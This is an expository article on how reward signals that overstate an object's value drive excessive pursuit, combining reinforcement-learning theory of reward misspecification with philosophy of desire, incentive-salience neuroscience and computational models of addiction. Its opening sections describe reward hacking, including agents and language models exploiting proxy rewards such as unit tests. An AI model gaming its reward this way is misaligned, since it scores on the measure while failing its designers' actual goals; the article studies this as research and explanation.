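# Reward signals that overstate the value of their objects, and how they drive excessive pursuit in designed agents

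## Reward, value and what it means to overstate an object

A reward signal overstates an object, which may be an item, an event or a state of the world, when it values that object too highly compared with everything else the agent could pursue. The agent may then pursue that object too much, even if it learns and plans without error. Philosophers have described this fault in human desire, neuroscientists in the brain's systems for learning and motivation, and decision analysts in the choice among uncertain estimates. In artificial intelligence, it is part of the wider problem of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train it but does badly at what its designers wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

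### Agents, rewards and proxies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state of its environment and takes an action, which leads to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in every state. A reward is a number attached to a state, or to a step from one state to the next. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole sequence of steps. Many models discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1.

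Value differs from reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard definitions, in which the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only when it hands over a parcel. Its charging dock then has zero reward, but it has a high value if the robot's policy is to charge there and go on to make many deliveries. If the policy is never to leave the dock, the dock's value is zero too. Averaging value over the possible starting states gives each policy a single number, which can be used to rank policies from worst to best.

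The true reward, written r, is the function that captures what the designer actually wants or what is actually good for the agent. Designers can seldom write it down, so they use a substitute that is easier to measure or optimise, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For example, a recommender system that should serve its users' well-being is instead rewarded for clicks and watch time, because engineers can count those. The substitute is called a proxy reward, written r̂. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a neural network that learns from human or automated judgements to score another model's outputs. Rewards that look objective are usually proxies too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that unit tests only partly cover a program's behaviour, and that automatic checks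 of mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps.

### Overstatement is relative

The simplest definition of overstatement would compare the two numbers, r̂ and r, for the same object. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does roughly this, defining reward hacking by the existence of a state and action whose proxy reward far exceeds the true one. But the size of a reward is meaningless on its own. Multiplying every true reward by 1,000 also multiplies every return by 1,000, so the ranking of policies and the agent's behavior stay the same, even though every positive reward now far exceeds its true counterpart. Small gaps are no more informative. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a reward function scaled down to almost nothing and its negative can be arbitrarily close while ranking policies in opposite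 orders.

The same paper states exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. One function must turn into the other through some combination of these operations:

- positive scaling, which multiplies all rewards by the same positive constant;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of states;
- redistribution, which moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

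Potential shaping shows that a proxy can give a large reward for reaching an object without overstating the object's value. Let the potential Φ be 5 in one room and 0 everywhere else. The agent receives an extra 5γ when it enters the room and loses 5 when it leaves at the next step. Discounting reduces that loss to 5γ, so the two amounts cancel. The reward for entering is therefore not enough to judge whether the proxy overstates the room's value.

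Adding a constant to every reward can reverse which behavior is best when runs of the task differ in length. It doesn't change the ranking of policies if every possible run from a given state has the same length. Nor does it change the ranking if rewards are discounted and the task never ends, because the constant is then a special case of potential shaping, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. A route of 3 steps returns −3 and a route of 7 steps returns −7, so the shorter route is better. If 2 is added to each reward, the routes return 3 and 7, and the best policy is never to reach the goal.

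When a system learns rewards from people's choices, a person usually compares two stretches of behaviour of equal length, and the learner assumes that the person favours the one with the larger sum of rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes both sums by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. As Knox and colleagues show, the data therefore can't determine the constant. The learner's choice of constant is arbitrary, even though the resulting behaviour may depend on it.

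A usable definition fixes the scale at two points, much as a thermometer does. Take a baseline outcome, such as what happens if the agent does nothing, and a reference outcome that both functions place above the baseline. An outcome here means a whole course of events with its total reward, so that differences in length already count. Then rescale each function so that the baseline gets 0 and the reference gets 1:

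rescaled r̂(o) = (r̂(o) − r̂(baseline)) / (r̂(reference) − r̂(baseline)),

and likewise for r. The two functions now agree at both fixed points. The proxy overstates an object o if its rescaled figure for o is higher than the true one. An invented case with four outcomes shows how far this can depart from the raw numbers:

| Outcome | r | r̂ | r, rescaled | r̂, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
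| Reference | 4 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Object A | 6 | 90 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Object B | 8 | 70 | 2 | 1.5 |

The proxy overstates A and understates B, even though its raw figure for B is 62 higher than the true figure. An agent that can have only one takes A and gives up 2 units of true reward.

Whether A's reward counts as overstated still depends on the reference. If A were the reference, its reward would be correct by definition, and the old reference outcome's reward would be too low. The agent would make the same choices under either description. It therefore makes sense to choose a reference outcome whose true reward the designer can check.

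### Excessive pursuit

Excessive pursuit means giving an object more time, effort or resources than the true reward justifies, at a loss of true reward. The loss is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the agent's policy. The definition requires a loss because an overstatement often doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose an agent can take one of three jobs, with true rewards of 5, 3 and 1, or do nothing for a reward of 0. A proxy that raises the best job from 5 to 50 doesn't change the agent's choice, since the agent would have taken that job anyway. Raising only the middle job, from 3 to 4, has no effect either. The agent switches to the middle job only if the proxy raises it above 5, and it then loses 2 units of true reward.

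Inflating the reward for the best job is harmless only while the agent can be sure of getting that job. An agent might instead have to choose between the middle job for certain and a coin toss that yields either the best job or nothing. Under the true reward, the toss is worth 2.5 and the middle job 3. Under the proxy, the toss is worth 25, so the agent gambles. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference order of the true reward. In this example, the proxy preserves the order of the three jobs but reverses the order of the toss and the certain job, so comparing rankings over single outcomes can miss an overstatement.

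In their work on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. So almost any overstatement could mislead an agent, but whether it does depends on which options the agent has.

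In their example, a cleaning robot's true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Relative to the kitchen, the proxy overstates the attic by a factor of three. If the robot has time for the whole house, it cleans every room under either function and loses nothing. But when time is short and it must choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms together, the proxy gives 2 for the pair and 1 for the kitchen, so the robot cleans the pair and earns a true reward of 2.5 instead of 3.

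A learning agent may also never discover an object that its proxy inflates. Shang and colleagues analyse policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models on rewards, which shifts probability towards outputs that score above the current average. They prove that a wrong reward for an output has a negligible effect if the model is very unlikely to produce that output at the start, though this guarantee weakens the longer training runs. Some errors help, because a proxy that scores a mediocre output too low can keep training from stalling there on the way to a better one. The proofs cover a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients, so they do not settle how common harmless errors are in practice, but they do show that the size of a reward error does not by itself determine how much value is lost.

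### Ten units of effort

When effort is divisible, overstatement works more smoothly. Let an agent split 10 units of effort between two activities, with x units for the first and 10 − x for the second. The true reward is

r(x) = √x + √(10 − x).

Each further unit of effort spent on an activity adds less reward than the one before. The best split is where a little more effort would add the same amount to either activity. This happens at x = 5, where the true reward is 2√5, or about 4.47.

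Now let the proxy double the first term: r̂(x) = 2√x + √(10 − x). The agent shifts effort to the first activity until both activities have equal marginal gains under the proxy, at 1/√x = 1/(2√(10 − x)). Squaring both sides gives x = 4(10 − x), so x = 8. The true reward falls to √8 + √2, about 4.24, while the proxy reward rises from 6.71 at the even split to 7.07. The proxy includes the right activities in the wrong proportion, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. Doubling both terms would have left x at 5.

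For a general factor k in place of 2, the agent chooses x = 10k²/(k² + 1), and the loss grows unevenly:

| Factor k on the first term | Effort on the first activity | True reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.472 | none |
| 1.1 | 5.48 | 4.467 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8.00 | 4.243 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 9.00 | 4.000 | 10.6% |
| 10 | 9.90 | 3.461 | 22.6% |

Unlike the agent with three jobs, this one responds to every overstatement, however slight. Slight overstatements reduce its total reward only a little, because near the best split each activity gains almost what the other loses. The loss is also limited in this example, since an agent that gives everything to the first activity still earns √10, about 3.16. Diminishing returns make the error smaller than it would be with linear rewards, where the agent would put all 10 units into the first activity as soon as k exceeded 1.

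An agent can do worse than the best policy without doing harm. At x = 8 the agent still earns 4.24, whereas an idle agent would earn nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds on this distinction by counting performance as detrimental only if it falls below a baseline, the value the world would attain with no agent deployed. To grade how bad detrimental performance is, the paper adds a second reference value, that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline but stays far from the second value.

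*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different threshold, the true reward of a base policy such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leads to less true reward than that. The agent at x = 8 would fall below the threshold if the base policy split effort evenly, but above it if the base policy put all its effort into one activity. In both cases the agent's pursuit is excessive as defined above, because it could have earned a true reward of 4.47.

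### Where the inflation can enter

An observer who saw only that the agent spent 8 units on the first activity could not tell where the doubling came from. The agent might estimate the object's worth correctly but desire it too strongly when choosing, because its motivational gain, the factor that converts learnt worth into a pull towards the object, is too high. The learning signal might push the estimate itself upward with each encounter, although the object has become no better. The reward function might assign the object too much worth, which the agent then learns correctly. Or the inflation might come from selecting among estimates, even if none of them is biased, because the option that looks best out of many is likely to be one that the agent has overestimated by chance.

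## Desires that present their objects as better than they are

Whether a desire can overstate its object depends on what a desire is. Lauria and Deonna (2017) contrast two classical answers in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire. On the motivational view, which most philosophers since David Hume have taken for granted, a desire to hear a symphony is just an inclination to go and hear it. On the evaluative view, which dates back at least to Aristotle, the desire is a positive evaluation, in which hearing the symphony strikes the person as good.

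Only the evaluative view allows a desire itself to be mistaken. Philosophers often say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, meaning that a belief should change to match the world, while the world should change to match a desire. So if a desire is only an inclination, it may be harmful or inconveniently strong, but it can't be false. On the evaluative view, a desire can go wrong much as eyesight does, because its object can seem good, or very good, when it isn't.

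### Desires as appearances of value

In a classic case for the evaluative view, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man doesn't want to hear anything, takes no satisfaction in turning the dial and feels no discomfort if he can't reach it. He is inclined to turn on radios, but it seems odd to say that he desires to, because he sees nothing good in doing so. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, adds that if the smooth motion of the dial seems pleasant to the man, he has an apparent reason to turn it, and his behaviour makes sense. A defender of the motivational view could reply that such appearances usually accompany desires without being part of them.

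The simplest evaluative theory equates a desire with a belief that its object is good. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, rejects this theory using an example from Gary Watson. An exhausted mother, bathing a baby that won't stop crying, desires for a moment to drown it, but even then she doesn't believe that drowning it would be good. Ascribing that belief to her would mistake temptation for contradictory beliefs. Perception is a better model of desire, because an object can seem good to someone who believes it isn't, just as a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

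David Velleman raises a further objection to the comparison with perception. Seeing a stick as bent is usually thought to require the concept of being bent, but toddlers want things before they have any concept of goodness. Hawkins answers that a desire is an "evaluative impression", a feeling that some response, such as grabbing or drinking, fits an object. Infants seem to react to physical objects as solid and continuous before they can think about solidity, and a feeling of fit could likewise come before any thought about what is good. In adults, this capacity works partly independently of judgement, so a thing can keep seeming good to someone who is sure it is bad. Hawkins's evidence is mostly about how desire feels, and she accepts that the theory needs empirical support. She also leaves open whether thirst and passing whims involve any evaluation.

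Alex Gregory, who defends the belief theory, objects that desires respond to evidence but appearances don't. A person who wants a third cup of coffee may stop wanting it after remembering that it would cause nausea, whereas the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to a viewer who knows their lengths. McCormack replies that evidence affects desires indirectly, by changing how a person pictures the object. For example, a vegan who learns that marshmallows contain gelatine may at once find them repulsive. However, a desire for coffee can survive the knowledge that the coffee won't be enjoyable. Better information should therefore correct an overstatement that rests on a false picture of the object, but it may not correct one that persists when the picture is accurate.

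### Caring too much for a real good

People often desire good things excessively because they overestimate how good those things are. Richard Arneson reports that the philosopher Robert Adams describes idolatry as caring for a finite good in a way that only an infinite good would merit. Someone who idolises a career may be right that it is worth having and wrong only about how much it is worth. They treat it as if no amount of friendship or health could outweigh it, so they will sacrifice any amount of either for a small professional gain. One can accept this diagnosis without believing that an infinite good exists, since it is enough to compare finite goods with one another.

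In Buddhist accounts, attachment magnifies an object's attractive qualities, so a person clings to something better than what is really there. The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen gives ideas of this kind a computational reading in *Painful Intelligence* (2022), where he treats frustration as the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of what it expected. On this reading, an exaggerated expectation can both lead a person to choose a worse option and leave them frustrated with it. Suppose a person passes up an option worth 7 for one that seems to be worth 10 but turns out to be worth 6. They get 1 unit less reward than the other option would have given them and 4 units less than they expected. Habituation or comparison with other people may later make the prize seem even smaller.

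The "Contemplative AI" proposal (2025) applies Buddhist ideas to language models, including the idea that an agent should hold its goals lightly. It tests prompts that ask a model to reflect on contemplative principles, using a safety benchmark and a measure of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Neither test measures whether a system gives an object more effort than the object merits, so better scores are not evidence that the prompts reduce excessive pursuit.

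### Wanting without expecting

In Hyvärinen's reading, the agent's expectations are exaggerated. Research on incentive salience suggests that a desire can also be stronger than the agent's own expectations warrant. Incentive salience is the motivational pull of a reward, or of a cue that an animal has learnt to associate with it. Neuroscientists call this pull "wanting" and the pleasure of the reward "liking". The quotation marks distinguish "wanting" from ordinary wanting, which rests on a prediction of how good the reward will be. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the idea grew out of the work of the psychologists Dalbir Bindra, who proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivational properties of the rewards they predict, and Frederick Toates, who added in the 1980s that the strength of a cue's pull depends on the animal's bodily state.

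Experimenters measure a rat's "wanting" by how hard it tries to get something. They measure "liking" by facial reactions to tastes, such as tongue protrusions, which rats share with monkeys and human infants. The two measures can diverge. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98% of the dopamine neurons in two brain regions involved in motivation. The rats would have starved without tube feeding, yet they showed normal signs of pleasure when food was put in their mouths.

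Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turn the theory into a formula. They split the learnt value V of a cue into the immediate reward r and the discounted value of what follows. When the animal meets the cue again, its brain multiplies the immediate part by a gain factor κ (kappa), which depends on the current state of the body and of the dopamine system:

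incentive value = κr + γV(next state).

If κ is 1, the cue's pull equals its learnt value. Hunger or a stimulant drug can raise κ above 1, and satiety can lower it below 1. Changing κ does not change the learnt value, V, so the animal's memory of how good the reward was stays intact while the cue's pull rises and falls. κ is also specific to a type of reward, so a rat short of sodium mostly "wants" salt and an addict mostly "wants" drugs.

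Because κ acts only on the immediate reward, raising it increases the incentive value only of cues that come right before a reward. Suppose a second cue follows the first, and sugar worth 1 comes right after. With γ at 0.9, the first cue has an incentive value of 0.9, because all of its value lies in the next state. The second has an incentive value of κ, which is normally 1, so the two are nearly equal. If a drug raises κ to 3, the second cue's incentive value triples and the first cue's stays at 0.9.

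Multiplying by a positive number can't make an unpleasant thing attractive, so Zhang and colleagues use a second version for such reversals, in which the brain adds log κ to the reward. When κ is 5, this adds about 1.6, which raises a reward of −1.3 to about +0.3. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disliked of three salt solutions the most attractive, whereas addition keeps the three in their original order.

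An earlier model by McClure, Daw and Montague equated "wanting" with learnt value. In that model, a change in state can affect how strongly a cue attracts the animal only after the animal has experienced the reward again and registered a reward prediction error, the gap between what it expected and what it got. The κ model predicts that the attraction changes the first time the animal meets the cue in the new state.

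### Salt, sugar and shocks

Berridge's laboratory tested this prediction with salt. Rats learnt that one tone came before a squirt of solution three times as salty as seawater, that another came before sugar, and that a third meant nothing. The experimenters recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that the brain's motivational signals pass through, and found strong firing only for the sugar tone. They then gave the rats injections that depleted their sodium overnight. The rats had never lacked salt before, and they could not taste any until the test was over. When the tones were played again without the solutions, the salt tone set off at least as much firing as the sugar tone, while responses to the other two tones did not increase.

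Robinson and Berridge reported a behavioural version in 2013, in which a metal lever signalled a solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learnt to avoid the lever. When it first appeared after they had been depleted of sodium, they approached and gnawed it, although they had only ever found the solution disgusting.

These experiments show that a cue's pull can change without new experience of the reward, but they don't show that the pull overstates the reward's value. A rat short of sodium needs salt, so a stronger pull towards salt benefits it. The pleasure of tasting salt also increases in this state, so the experiments don't separate "wanting" from "liking", as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

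A rival explanation for the salt results is that the rat uses a mental model of its world to infer that the tone means salt and that salt would now be good. Zhang and colleagues concede that a planner that looks far enough ahead could revalue the tone without tasting salt. They object that in related experiments with sugar, a cue's effect on behaviour fades almost as soon as the cue stops, although the drug state that strengthened it continues. A planner that had worked out a better goal would have no obvious reason to drop it whenever the cue stopped and resume it whenever the cue returned.

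The role of dopamine in salt appetite is less certain. In the experiments reported in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to most accounts of "wanting", did not change salt appetite. This result does not cast doubt on the rats' change of behaviour, but it leaves the change unexplained and suggests that κ may not have the same biological basis for every reward.

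Experiments with amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, come closer to overstatement. In a study by Cindy Wyvell, described by Holton and Berridge, rats learnt to press a lever for sugar and, on separate days, learnt that a sound meant free sugar. Wyvell then injected tiny amounts of amphetamine into the brains of one group and an inert substance into those of another. The drug did not increase the rats' facial signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar or make them press the lever more in the absence of the sound. When the sound played, both groups pressed more, but the amphetamine group pressed more than four times as often as before and over 50% more than the other group. The extra pressing stopped when the sound did. Other rats had received amphetamine earlier, but none for ten days. The sound made them press twice as often as rats that had not previously received the drug, which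 suggests that it had changed their brains lastingly.

Neural recordings fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues report a study that used two cues in sequence before sugar, as in the example above. Ventral pallidum neurons normally responded most to the first cue. In rats on amphetamine or with a history of heavy doses, the response shifted towards the second cue from the first time it was presented, while the response to the sugar itself stayed the same. These results fit the pattern only on the assumption that the first cue carries the most predictive information and the second the most motivation. Film of the rats partly supports this assumption, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish far more during the second cue.

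Warlow and colleagues (2020) used light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala when rats encountered a rod that delivered electric shocks. The rats repeatedly returned to the rod and touched it, shocking themselves each time. Touching the rod had no evident benefit, so the case that the desire overstated its object's value is much stronger here than with salt. Because the stimulation was artificial, the result does not show how often attractions to harmful objects arise naturally.

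### Can a pull overstate anything?

The main objection to this use of the evidence comes from the motivational view. Overstating something means representing it as better than it is, but incentive salience is neither a judgement nor a prediction. Wyvell's rats apparently did not expect the sugar to be better than before. If the sound only made them press harder, they do not seem to have been wrong about anything.

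The functional definition of overstatement avoids the problem because it doesn't require a judgement, only some quantity that guides choice and a true reward to compare it with. Suppose that a rat's true rewards are 0 for doing nothing, 1 for plain food and 0.8 for sugar, and that the pull of each normally matches its reward. If a drug doubles the pull of sugar alone, to 1.6, the rat chooses the sugar and gets 0.2 less reward than it would have from plain food. The pull has overstated the sugar, whatever the rat believes. If the drug doubles the pull of everything, the rat may become more energetic, but the proportions stay the same, so the drug overstates nothing. So it matters that Wyvell's rats worked harder only when they heard the sugar sound.

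By the functional definition, Quinn's man overstates the worth of turning on radios if he neglects better things in order to do it, even though turning on radios doesn't seem good to him at all. The definition identifies choices that go wrong because a pull is too strong, but it can't show that the agent sees the object falsely, which is the error Hawkins and the Buddhist accounts describe.

The definition also depends on a standard for the agent's own good, which may differ depending on whether it is based on pleasure, bodily need or considered judgement. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for an outside standard by calling a want irrational if its decision utility, the weight an option carries in choice, is far above its predicted utility, the benefit the agent expects from it. An addict's craving for a drug is irrational by this test if the addict expects little pleasure from it. But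 if the addict's expectations are as inflated as the craving, the craving counts as rational, so the test misses some cases that a comparison with the true reward would catch.

Holton and Berridge argue that a desire can be defective even though it is not a belief. They begin with a simple way for an animal to keep track of how good a food is. After n samples, it corrects its running average by a fraction of the difference between the new sample's value and the old average:

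new average = old average + (new value − old average)/(n + 1).

If five samples of a food have averaged 4 in value and the sixth is worth 10, the average rises to 5. In learning theories, such corrections update predictions. Holton and Berridge propose that the brain can also use the corrections to set the strength of a desire directly, without any belief about what the food will be like. They identify the correction signal with dopamine and suggest that the animal attaches the signal to whatever it is consuming at the time.

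An addictive drug triggers the signal artificially, so a strong desire forms whether or not the drug has done the person any good. In David Redish's model of addiction, by contrast, the drug inflates the learnt value itself. If Holton and Berridge are right, the desire comes from a malfunction in a system that normally directs desires towards what is beneficial, and they regard such a desire as clearly irrational. Their argument explains how a desire can be in error, which the functional definition does not, but it covers only desires with a faulty origin. A desire for gambling may begin with real enjoyment and continue after the enjoyment has gone, without any such malfunction.

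### Strong desires that people can resist

The same theory explains why knowing that a drug is bad for them doesn't help addicts much. Their craving never depended on thinking the drug was good, so changing that judgment doesn't remove it. Some theorists conclude that addicts have no choice. William James quoted a drinker who said he would cross the path of a constantly firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge reply that real addicts would walk round the cannon or wait for a pause. Smokers get through long flights, and addicted airline pilots who must pass frequent drug tests to keep their jobs are remarkably good at giving up. Holton and Berridge take a middle position, that a craving leads to action unless something stops it. Self-control can stop it, but this takes effort and doesn't always work.

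In *Craving for drugs*, Pickard (2024) also argues that cravings are not irresistible, and examines the animal experiments that seem to show otherwise. In early studies, rats with unlimited access to cocaine kept pressing a lever for it while neglecting food and water, and 90% died within three weeks. Cocaine suppresses hunger and thirst, which may explain part of the neglect. Pickard adds that persistence alone doesn't show that the rats had a powerful desire, because they might have been pressing out of habit.

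Experimenters can test for habit by making a reward unattractive, for example by letting a rat eat its fill beforehand, and then measuring how much it presses a lever that no longer delivers anything. A rat that was pressing because it wanted the food now presses less. After long training, rats press as much as before, even for ordinary food, so they can't be pressing because they want the reward. Even these rats eventually stop if nothing comes, and they usually stop if they can taste a reward that has become unpleasant.

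Pickard distinguishes between cravings triggered by cues, cravings that serve a goal, and cravings based on an attachment to the drug. The κ model applies most directly to the first kind, because its gain acts on the pull of cues. The model doesn't imply that anyone is powerless, because a person can resist most cravings and still pursue the drug excessively. For example, a former smoker who meets twenty cues a week and resists nineteen still smokes every week.

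## Learning signals that keep raising an object's value

In the κ model, a drug changes how strongly a cue attracts an animal but doesn't change the cue's learnt value. A drug might also inflate the learnt value by interfering with the signal the brain uses to correct its estimates. How far the value then rises depends on whether further learning can cancel the interference.

### How learnt values settle

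Temporal-difference learning is a standard method for estimating the value of states from experience. Each time the agent moves to a new state, it calculates its reward prediction error, written δ (delta):

δ = γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now).

Here R is the reward on entering the new state, V(now) and V(next) are the estimated values of the old and new states, and d is the time the agent spent in the old state. A longer wait means a heavier discount. The agent then adds ηδ to V(now), where the learning rate η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

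Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, illustrates the error with a soda machine. Someone who pays for one soda and gets two has a positive error and becomes more willing to use the machine. Someone who gets nothing has a negative error and becomes less willing. Someone who gets exactly one has an error of zero and learns nothing, but still enjoys the drink.

Suppose a cue always leads to a reward worth 1, and nothing follows the reward. With no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1, the cue's value rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first reward, 0.19 after the second and 0.271 after the third. Each error is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the value levels off at 1. The rule also corrects estimates that are too high. If the value were 2, the next error would be −1 and the value would fall to 1.9. An agent can therefore receive an ordinary reward any number of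 times without learning to overvalue it.

Dopamine neurons seem to signal this error. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found that they fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward, but not when a cue has predicted the reward. With training, the burst moves from the reward to the cue, and the neurons pause if the expected reward fails to arrive. P. Read Montague and colleagues recognised in 1996 that this pattern matches δ.

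### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine levels chemically, however well the animal has predicted its effects. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, reasoned that if dopamine carries the error signal, the brain will register every dose as better than expected. He therefore changed the error to

δ = max(γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D),

where R is the drug's ordinary reward and D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes. The formula takes the larger of the two quantities, so the error can never fall below D.

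Without this floor, D would act as a little extra reward. The error would reach zero once the cue's value equalled R + D, and the value would settle there. With the floor, the error stays positive however high the value climbs. In one of his simulations, Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. The table applies those figures to the one-step example, again with no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1:

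| Times received | Value of cue for natural reward | Value of cue for drug, no floor | Value of cue for drug, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 436 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 2.002 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

With the floor, the value passes 1 at the 36th dose. Each further dose adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025, so 400 more doses double it. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) gives the general rule that every dose raises the value by at least the learning rate times D.

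The drug's reward is 1 throughout, so the overstatement doesn't come from the reward function. The learnt value becomes too high only after the agent has learnt what the drug is worth, and the error then grows with every dose. Redish uses this to explain how casual use turns into compulsion. The ordinary reward accounts for early use and the accumulated surges for later use, even if the brain never becomes more sensitive to the drug.

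The inflation also spreads to earlier cues, unlike the boost in the κ model. A cue two steps before the drug causes no surge itself, but it comes to predict a state whose value keeps rising, so its value rises too.

### Rival rewards and rising costs

Redish simulated an agent that chose between a path to the drug and a path to an ordinary reward, with probabilities proportional to their learnt values. The agent chose the drug less often when the ordinary reward was larger, and more often as it gained experience of the drug. Under this rule, if the ordinary reward is worth 2 and the drug has a learnt value of 1, the agent chooses the ordinary reward two-thirds of the time. That share falls to half when the drug's learnt value reaches 2, and to a third when it reaches 4. The agent's average reward per choice falls from 1.67 to 1.5 and then to 1.33, although the actual rewards are still 2 for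 the ordinary reward and 1 for the drug.

People who can choose between cocaine and money also take less cocaine when they are offered more money. Some treatment programmes use this by giving patients vouchers for staying off drugs. The model implies that vouchers work best early on, before the drug's value has grown, and Redish suggests this may be why they don't always succeed.

A further simulation attached a cost to each choice and counted the agent's choices as a fraction of the number it made when choices were free. Each extra 0.1 of cost cut this fraction by about 15 percentage points for natural rewards and about 8 for the drug (slopes of −1.5 and −0.8). Studies of drug users have also found that demand responds weakly to price, which economists call inelastic demand. This match only modestly supports the model, because any agent that valued the drug highly would tolerate higher costs,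 even if the value had stopped growing. The model's more distinctive prediction is that sensitivity to cost keeps declining with use. According to Redish, the economists' theory of "rational addiction", in which users maximise their utility over time, predicts about the same sensitivity for drugs as for natural rewards.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated exposure to a drug. In one variant of the model, he multiplied every reward and surge by a factor that shrank by 1% with each dose. All values then stayed finite, but the results were similar. In the one-step example, the drug's value levels off at about 1, but after 400 doses the shrinking factor has reduced the learnt value of a natural reward from 1 to about 0.02. The natural reward's value can fall because its errors can be negative, whereas the drug's error never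 is. The agent's choice depends on how the values compare, so it can pursue the drug excessively without valuing it infinitely.

Dezfouli and colleagues object that such a factor has no clear use in making decisions. In their model, the brain measures rewards against a baseline, normally the average reward it has been getting, and long drug use pushes this baseline abnormally high. They cite experiments by Ahmed and Koob in which the brain's reward threshold rose in rats with extended access to cocaine, but not in rats with limited access. The rising baseline offsets the surge, so the drug's value stops growing and later declines somewhat. It also makes natural rewards less effective, which fits studies of cocaine users. In Redish's original model, by contrast, past drug use does not impair learning about natural rewards.

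### Tests of the model

Redish's model predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug. Phillips and colleagues had already seen both in rats that had learnt to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Aragona and colleagues later found that the two bursts occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, the cue burst in the core and the drug burst in the shell. Redish accepts that this is more complicated than his model. The double burst is weak evidence for runaway learning, because a drug that releases dopamine directly should produce a burst whether or not the animal learns anything from it.

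Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive than the removed one. If rats learn how much cocaine to expect, it should have become less attractive, because it now delivered less. Redish reports that the results didn't fit his model, which predicted the first outcome.

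The best-known test uses an effect called blocking. An animal that has learnt that a tone predicts food learns little about a light later added to the tone, because the food no longer produces an error to learn from. If a drug produces a positive error every time, the animal should learn about the light as well. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking occurred as usual.

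Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine is a poor test. It makes dopamine linger outside cells but reduces the firing of dopamine neurons, so it may not imitate the brief bursts that signal the prediction error. Nicotine increases those bursts. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. In the blocking groups, one cue accompanied the reward for ten days, then both cues accompanied it for four more. In the comparison groups, the first cue never coincided with the reward, so it couldn't block learning about the second. The rats could then press a lever to turn on the second cue.

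With food, rats in the blocking group made 59% of their presses on that lever and rats in the comparison group made 69%, which is a blocking effect. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%. But neither nicotine group differed reliably from the 50% expected from random pressing, so these rats may have learnt too little about the second cue for blocking to show. The effect of pairing also did not differ significantly between food and nicotine (p = 0.08).

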